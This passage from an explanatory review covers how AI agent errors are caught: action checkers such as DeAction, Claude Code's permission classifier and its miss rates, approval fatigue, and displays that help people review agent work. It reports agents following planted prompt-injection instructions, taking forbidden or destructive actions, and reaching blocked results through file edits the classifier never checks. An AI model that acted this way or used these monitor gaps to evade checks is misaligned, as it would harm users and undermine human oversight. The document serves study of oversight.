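| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

A smile is almost no help in telling whether the robot has made a mistake. A grimace is much better evidence, but nearly four out of five errors didn't produce one. People also reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong, and some mistook correct behavior, such as gripping a cup tightly, for an error.

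People in groups said something informative about 96 percent of the errors, compared with 15 percent when they were alone. This is a problem for detectors that rely on speech, because many operators work alone.

Reactions also changed as errors accumulated. Of the 13 visits with more than one error, people disengaged in 6, for example by looking at their phones or walking away, and stepped in to help the robot in 9, so some visits included both. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), models trained separately for each person detected errors with 93.5 percent accuracy, but only 74 percent when they were trained on reactions to first errors and tested on reactions to later ones. A detector can therefore become less accurate as errors accumulate.

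All of these signals come from people who are watching the machine or touching its controls. A user who asks a software agent to clean up old branches and then goes to lunch won't react until long after the agent has deleted them.

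## Can a proposed action be checked against the user's request before it runs?

A second program can check each action a software agent proposes before the action runs, even when the user is away. This checker has the user's request, a record of earlier steps and the proposed action, but it must predict what the action will do.

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, define what such a checker should look for. They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions, and misaligned if it fails any of them. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a video and save them in the same folder:

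| Condition | Example of a failure | Kind of misaligned action |
|---|---|---|
| The action serves the user's request, not someone else's instructions | The agent obeys a pop-up telling it to install a program | Malicious instruction following |
| It has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences | The agent deletes the video | Harmful unintended behavior |
| It could reasonably contribute to the task, directly or indirectly | The agent opens the user's calendar | Other task-irrelevant behavior |

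An aligned action can be inefficient or unsuccessful. An agent that looks for the video in the wrong folder first is still trying to do the task. A misaligned action is roughly a mismatch, except that the checker has to use the request as a stand-in for the user's intent.

### Collecting misaligned actions

Ning and colleagues built a benchmark to test checkers, using 558 recorded agent runs with 2,264 labelled steps. Of the steps, 1,000 are misaligned: 562 follow malicious instructions, 210 cause unintended harm and 228 are irrelevant to the task.

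The researchers collected the malicious cases by running agents from 2024 and 2025 on four existing sets of tasks with instructions planted on the screen, and keeping the runs in which the attack succeeded. These runs also contained 158 misaligned actions that the attacks had not caused, but only about a sixth of those were harmful.

The researchers therefore added harmful mistakes to ordinary runs. A language model chose one of 13 types of harm, such as deleting a file, and a point in the run where the agent might plausibly have done it. An agent then carried out the harmful action as a separate task, and the researchers inserted its essential commands into the original run and replayed the combined run. In one case, the agent correctly extracts the subtitles from a video and then deletes the video, as if to clean up.

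Three people labelled each step independently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of their disagreements were about how serious a harm was. This agreement shows that people can apply the definition consistently, but not that the users who made the requests would have agreed with the labels. The labellers could also see the screen after each action, which a checker can't.

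### A quick check, then a slow one

Ning and colleagues' checker, DeAction, starts with a quick check. A language model gives one sentence of reasoning and judges whether the proposed action is clearly and directly part of the task. If it is, the action runs.

Otherwise, the model does a longer analysis in four parts. For the command that deletes the video, it might go as follows:

1. **Planted instructions:** nothing on the screen is trying to redirect the agent.
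2. **Meaning of the action:** the command removes the original video file.
3. **Likely outcome:** the user loses the video.
4. **Fit with the request:** the user asked for the subtitles and did not ask to delete anything, so the action is misaligned.

The second part can be difficult because many actions are just clicks at particular coordinates, and the model has to work out which button is there.

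The checker also needs a record of what the agent has done so far. It gets a short written summary of each earlier step instead of old screenshots. A summary averages 41 tokens (pieces of words), compared with over 1,000 for a screenshot, and the checker was more accurate with summaries.

If DeAction rejects an action, it returns its analysis to the agent, which proposes another action. DeAction then checks the new action in the same way. In live tests, the researchers allowed up to three revisions.

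### What the checker catches

DeAction did best on the benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking. With that model, 89.9 percent of its alarms were right (its precision), and it caught 76.8 percent of the misaligned actions (its recall). Two earlier methods had precision between 47 and 61 percent, depending on the language model. A checker that rejected every step would have had a precision of 44 percent.

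DeAction caught 90 percent of the actions that followed malicious instructions, 74 percent of the harmful unintended actions and 68 percent of the irrelevant ones, according to a separate breakdown that implies a slightly higher overall recall of 81 percent. An agent's own mistakes lack the visible clue that a planted instruction often leaves on the screen. DeAction caught 72.5 percent of these mistakes in artificially altered runs and 66.5 percent of the others, so the benchmark may slightly overstate how well it would detect natural mistakes.

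Ning and colleagues also ran DeAction live with three agents from 2025. These tests used GPT-5.1 Instant, a faster model with lower precision (73.4 percent) and higher recall (86.4 percent).

| Agent | Successful attacks | User's task completed despite attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
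| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

The researchers chose the 50 tasks in the attack tests because attacks on them often succeeded. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, successful attacks fell from 30 to 3. On ordinary tasks, the figures without a checker came from a public leaderboard, not from new runs, so the differences of a few points are weak evidence that DeAction helps or hurts performance. They suggest, however, that it doesn't seriously reduce it.

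Some newer agents are much harder to hijack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an outside evaluation in which 0.09 percent of attacks on the company's latest models succeeded without additional safeguards, while 19 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent already resists most attacks, a checker is mainly useful for catching the agent's own mistakes, which DeAction is worst at catching.

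Each step took 28.1 seconds on average, of which checking took 7.2 seconds. About 45 percent of actions passed the quick check, which took 3.2 seconds on average. Checking a step with GPT-5.1 Thinking cost about one cent. Using a smaller model for the quick check and the summaries reduced this cost by 65 percent without making the checker less accurate.

### Why most alarms could be false

Nearly half of the steps in the benchmark are misaligned. The proportion is probably much lower in everyday use, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

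Ning and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate for good steps, but we can calculate it from their best result. The checker caught 768 of the 1,000 misaligned steps. If those were 89.9 percent of its alarms, it raised about 854 alarms, of which 86 were false. The benchmark has 1,264 good steps, so the false alarm rate was about 7 percent.

If the checker made errors at the same rates elsewhere, 10,000 steps would produce:

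| Share of steps that are misaligned | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 in 100, as in the benchmark | 3,392 | 381 | 90% |
| 10 in 100 | 768 | 614 | 56% |
| 1 in 100 | 77 | 676 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 682 | 1% |

If 1 step in 100 is misaligned, only about 1 alarm in 10 is correct. The checker's error rates are unchanged, but there are far more good steps for it to flag by mistake.

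Good steps in everyday use may also be easier to recognise than those in the benchmark, and the live tests give some evidence of this. With GPT-5.1 Instant, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 25 percent, but the checker flagged only 15.9 percent of all steps on ordinary tasks. Even so, if 1 step in 100 was misaligned and the checker caught every one, only about 1 alarm in 16 would have been correct.

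### Correcting instead of blocking

When DeAction raises an alarm, it asks the agent for another proposal, so a false alarm usually delays the task rather than ending it. If every alarm ended the task, a 7 percent false alarm rate would let the agent complete 20 correct steps only about 24 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

In the live tests, the checker flagged 16 percent of steps, and in 78 percent of those cases the agent then proposed an action that the checker accepted. Ning and colleagues count these steps as corrected, but the checker's acceptance doesn't show that the original actions were wrong. The agent could have replaced one good action with another, or explained itself better the second time. The stable success rate on ordinary tasks is better evidence that false alarms did little damage.

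Allowing revisions also gives a bad action more chances to get through. If an agent kept proposing misaligned actions and each had an independent 23 percent chance of escaping notice, at least one of four would get through about 65 percent of the time. The feedback should make this less likely, but a deployed system needs a limit on retries.

### The permission classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced a checker of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026. Users could already approve actions one by one or turn off the approval requests. The new auto mode uses a classifier built on a language model to approve or reject actions for them.

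The classifier reviews all actions, including shell commands and web access, except those that only read information or edit files inside the project folder. Programmers can usually undo those edits.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. Without this information, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up.

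The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model processes the same information again with step-by-step reasoning.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

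The overeager actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Because there were only 52, the 17 percent figure is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent.

The second stage lets through more of the dangerous actions, but the calculation for DeAction shows why this can be worth accepting in return for fewer false alarms. If 1 action in 100 were overeager, a classifier with these error rates would raise about 83 correct alarms and 40 false ones per 10,000 actions, so about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 were overeager, about one sixth would be correct. These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured the two error rates on different sets of actions.

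In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project's code) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

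When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and leaves the decision to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code also blocks an action if the check fails to return a verdict.

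### A test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests involving cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting branches or stored files. Some named an exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". There were always similar targets nearby that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

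The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 that went beyond what the benchmark allowed, a miss rate of 81.0 percent. It also blocked 19.8 percent of the permitted actions. The share of tasks completed safely rose only from 29.7 percent, when the same agent ran without any checks, to 32.8 percent with auto mode.

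Many of the forbidden actions that got through never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored files, which had the same effect in the test. Auto mode lets such edits through unchecked. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to evade the classifier. Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3 percent of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted ones.

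Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they were looking for the classifier's limits and Anthropic was measuring mistakes from real work. They tested only one model, on artificial tasks. Another language model judged the actions and agreed with a human on 44 of 50 actions.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the study directly. The company had already warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. It has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This reduced the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent on a set of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the improvement may not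 carry over to vague requests from ordinary users.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its subscription plans. It reported that the classifier had blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands planted in a test, far more than human reviewers had.

### Rules that nobody stated

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The checkers approved 54 percent of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93 percent in OpenAI's Codex and 80 percent in Qwen Code. These figures can't be used to rank the checkers, because each one reviewed a different agent's actions. The figures also vary between runs. Claude Code's checker reviewed the same 24 forbidden actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

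Yang and colleagues then found that in 132 of 143 cases, the forbidden action broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a request to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets didn't say whose files, but the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own. Ji and colleagues describe the answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but the later finding suggests that many of the misses in both studies were approvals of actions that the request hadn't ruled out.

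To test this, Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating its scope, such as that the agent may delete only files that are in the development environment, belong to Alex and are part of a particular component. The checkers then reviewed the same actions again:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
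| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the checkers had information they had previously lacked. A stronger model was much less effective. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because it refused to give a verdict on any action that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code blocked 134, up from 23.

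Some errors remained even when the scope was clear. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

Other misses happened because a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the results of an earlier search. In a common test procedure, stating the scope reduced misses from 58 to 9 percent, and adding the results of earlier actions reduced them to 2 percent. Without a stated scope, adding the results didn't help overall. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive these results because they might contain planted instructions, so including them could make attacks easier.

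The clearer requests improved the agents' behavior most. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, so there were none for the checkers to detect.

However, the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, which guaranteed that they were complete. They did not test partial or incorrect sentences, and as Jones and colleagues argue, people use natural language partly to avoid listing every constraint. Real mistakes can also involve limits users haven't thought to mention. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) bases its 69 tasks with incomplete instructions on documented incidents and warnings in tool manuals. Yang and colleagues suggest storing rules permanently, so that users don't have to repeat them, and having agents ask when the scope is unclear. They did not measure how often an agent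 would have to ask.

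## How well do people notice when a machine departs from what they wanted?

Automatic checks still leave some decisions to people. Claude Code hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, and the operator of a shared-control arm has to pull the other way if the arm heads for the wrong cup. These safeguards work only if the person notices that something is wrong.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants and other automated processes, argues that people are badly suited to monitoring automated machines. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave operators with the tasks they couldn't automate. These usually include watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

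Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people stopped paying effective attention after about half an hour when very little was happening on the display. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Taking over is also difficult. Manual skills fade without practice, and an operator who has only been watching doesn't know in detail what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who has to respond to a sudden fault doesn't have that time.

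Sometimes an operator can't verify a computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer can take more information into account than a person and do so faster. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, which is a poor safeguard if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. This is less of a problem when a result is easier to judge than to produce. The woman with the robot arm can't follow the software's calculations, but she can see that it is bringing her coffee. A programmer, however, often can't tell that a page of code is wrong by looking at it.

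Bainbridge also warned that a control system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. She therefore recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously".

### Wrong code that passes the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared obvious failures with hidden ones. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements.

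Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions. They did two rounds of three tasks, one of each kind, and after the first round they saw how their solutions had done.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

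Most of them had tried to check the code:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps. The biggest drop came between the first two rows, because many participants only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work.

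One task shows why this wasn't enough. The agent had to write a program that added up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member pays 50 dollars and gets 50 dollars back, the balance should be 0, but this program would report 50. A test with a cancelled charge would be relevant to the task, but the program would still give the right answer. Participants could find the defect by testing only if they thought to try a refund. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

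More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People seem to need the skill they are delegating in order to check the result, which fits Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. One of 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

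The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Participants made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Some of this improvement may be specific to the experiment. One participant said the first-round results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", a suspicion few people have at work.

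The 39 percent figure also depends on which defects the researchers planted, because success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on the billing task. The tasks were short and the agent's mistakes were scripted, so the experiment is better evidence of how checking fails than of how often it fails in practice.

### How long a warning lasts

A visible failure might make people more careful afterwards. One interviewee said that finding a made-up citation in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the defect.

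If this difference is real, a single success undid the effect of the warning. That would be a serious problem with reliable machines, because most of their errors follow a long series of successes. But the 9 percent figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants caught about 40 percent of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round.

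The researchers also looked for signs of whether someone was checking properly. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing. Neither heart rate nor breathing distinguished tasks in which people fixed the defect from those in which they missed it. Gaze differed slightly between these tasks across the whole group, but the pattern was unreliable. For example, people who fixed a defect settled their gaze on new points less often than people who missed one, yet participants who did both settled it on new points more often when they succeeded.

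Simpler measures were more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62 percent compared with 43), possibly because they were reading or thinking. However, finding and repairing a defect takes time, so a longer session may be a result of noticing the problem as well as a cause.

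People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also more useful than their confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. The ratings are only comparable within a person, because people who generally rated their checking highly didn't check more than others. Participants gave the ratings after finishing, when those who had found a defect knew that their checking had worked.

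### Approving one command after another

Participants in that experiment had several minutes to examine each piece of code, but someone who approves an agent's commands one at a time may see dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem Anthropic and others call approval fatigue.

Anthropic measured this in its 2026 test of the permission classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text was different.

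The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, from which we can work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tired human reviewer would have added little as a second check on the classifier. If the testers had reviewed everything it allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, raising the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

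The testers also got worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, since their own files weren't at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, which is the easiest case for a classifier. Claude Code's checker did much worse on the ambiguous requests that Yang and colleagues used. Anthropic's test doesn't show how people would have done on those requests, so the size of the classifier's advantage there is unknown.

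The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents, accepted that the classifier was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting planted instructions.

Data from ordinary use are consistent with approval fatigue but don't prove it. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests, but if 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, perfectly careful users would approve 99.9 percent. Users' responses to plans are more informative. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read and object to some of what they see, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

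Many users also avoid permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have turned them off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

The company also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose how to work, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their tasks were. The comparison also relied on a language model's grading.

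### Attention as a limited supply

Showing people more requests can make them less safe if they get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up the attention that the person needs for a dangerous one, even though referring more actions seems safer.

Figures from Anthropic's test allow a rough comparison of two hypothetical guards. Suppose the first refers every dangerous command to the user, but with so many harmless ones that the user refuses only 5 percent of the dangerous ones. The second refers only half of the dangerous commands, but sends so few requests that the user refuses 17 percent of those dangerous commands.

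| | Dangerous commands shown to the user | Refused when shown | Stopped overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with many requests | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Guard with few requests | 50% | 17% | 8.5% |

The guard that makes few requests stops more dangerous commands, even though it misses half of them. It could miss up to about 70 percent and still match the other guard. This calculation assumes that the number of requests caused the decline, but the testers may also have been tired or bored from the length of the session. Both guards perform very poorly, so a designer would need a refusal rate above 17 percent.

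Systems with almost the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

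### Watching instead of approving

Users can also let an agent work by itself and interrupt it if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code do this more as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. The share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted also rose, from 5 percent among newer users to about 9 percent among experienced ones.

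Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but interruptions could also become more common without users paying any more attention, because someone who approves everything in advance has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, while someone who approves each action can refuse it.

Users' reasons for interrupting don't show how many mismatches they missed either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions were probably responses to a mismatch. Claude itself sorted them into categories, because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions.

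On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can bring back users who have stopped watching, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

People would find it hard to watch continuously anyway. Half of the turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 1 in 1,000 took more than 45 minutes, and Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive for only half an hour. These data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic introduced the classifier, so users may supervise differently now.

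### How developers review an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 professional developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent as it worked. Most looked at its reasoning only when they had a particular reason to. They relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long.

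*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. It recommends supervising the agent while it runs, because some of its actions are damaging or irreversible.

The developers had practical reasons for not watching. They usually divided their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, and correcting it partway through often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. Short runs seem to have been common elsewhere too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation.

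Reviewing the output was hard in a different way. The agents produced a lot of code, which the developers understood less well than their own. When an agent fixed one problem, it could also change something else, so the developers had to review everything again. One said that they still read and approved every line of serious software. Others used shortcuts, each of which depends on an assumption:

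| Shortcut | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent followed the plan |
| Accepting code that passes the tests | The tests cover everything that matters |
| Skimming the code and the agent's summaries | Errors are noticeable at a glance |
| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area | The agent knows the area well enough |

The assumption about tests did not hold for the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Trusting the agent is especially risky in an area the developer doesn't know well, because they are least able to notice an error there. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed, which helps only if they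 don't make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations by people who can't inspect everything. Their interviews show that experienced developers use the shortcuts, but don't measure how many errors get through as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks.

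### Displays that explain what an agent did

Better displays might make reviewing easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this question with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays a trace, or record of its steps, with text and screenshots.

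In one study, participants used the existing display while the agent worked on three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

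Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and a trace could be wrong. One person ordering food read that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium task, one assumption would be that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

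Participants judged whether finished answers were correct:

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly. Visiting the aquarium's website and looking up the ticket prices is a good plan even if the agent then makes up one of the prices. However, each display came with different tasks, which could also explain these results.

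For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 73% | 77% |
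| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants correctly identified wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the study had so few people that the 95 percent confidence interval for this effect includes zero. The increase in misplaced confidence was larger relative to the variation between answers, but its interval only just excludes zero.

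The small gain in accuracy amounts to 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display, instead of 35 with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct verdicts came from right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary display.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks may have caused some of the misplaced confidence. The check marks reflected the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display still showed a green check mark. Bainbridge similarly wondered how much operators would learn about a process if a display presented the information so well that they didn't have to think about it.

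The new display may also help more than the study found. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the displays. People might not make that effort in everyday use. Many participants liked the list of assumptions, and some disagreed with assumptions on it and wanted to change them, which is possible only if a person knows the agent has made them.

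### Finding the choices a user should see

The researchers wrote the lists of requirements and assumptions by hand, but a working system would have to generate them. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether language models can pick out the choices in an agent's work that its user should check. It has three sets of 100 examples:

- In one set, the researchers deleted requirements from the description of a software project. The model has to find behavior in the code that the shortened description doesn't specify.
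- In another, they changed five behaviors in each project so that the code contradicted its description but still passed the existing tests. These changes resemble the silent defects that people missed.
- The last set consists of real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The model sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the choice that led to it.

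Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026. Given the raw record of a session, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of the real sessions. Long records were harder, and the average for three of the models fell from 67 percent in the shortest third of the sessions to 42 percent in the longest third.

The researchers also tried organising the record before giving it to the model. Their software does this with fixed rules rather than a language model. It divides the record into small pieces of evidence and groups each of the user's demands with the agent's actions and responses. It then groups related activities into tasks and links them, keeping references to the original source throughout. With the organised record, the models found relevant evidence in 37 to 61 percent of the real sessions.

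All eight models also got better at locating the changed code, but not all of them got better at explaining the changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved its score for locating changes from 0.46 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score for explaining them stayed at 0.60.

Sun and colleagues then added the method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. Codex told the user about the key issue in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. In one task, a program appeared to pass a connection test but had only reused stored responses and never contacted the live service. In another, the plan didn't specify which of two measures of success mattered more, so Codex asked the user.

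Five selected cases can't show how often the method would work in ordinary use. The benchmark also measures only what models can find, and doesn't test how people use those findings. A warning about an unstated choice could prompt a user to check it, but a list without warnings could create the same false confidence as a row of green ticks.

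## Which assumptions of standard usability testing fail when the machine can act on its own?

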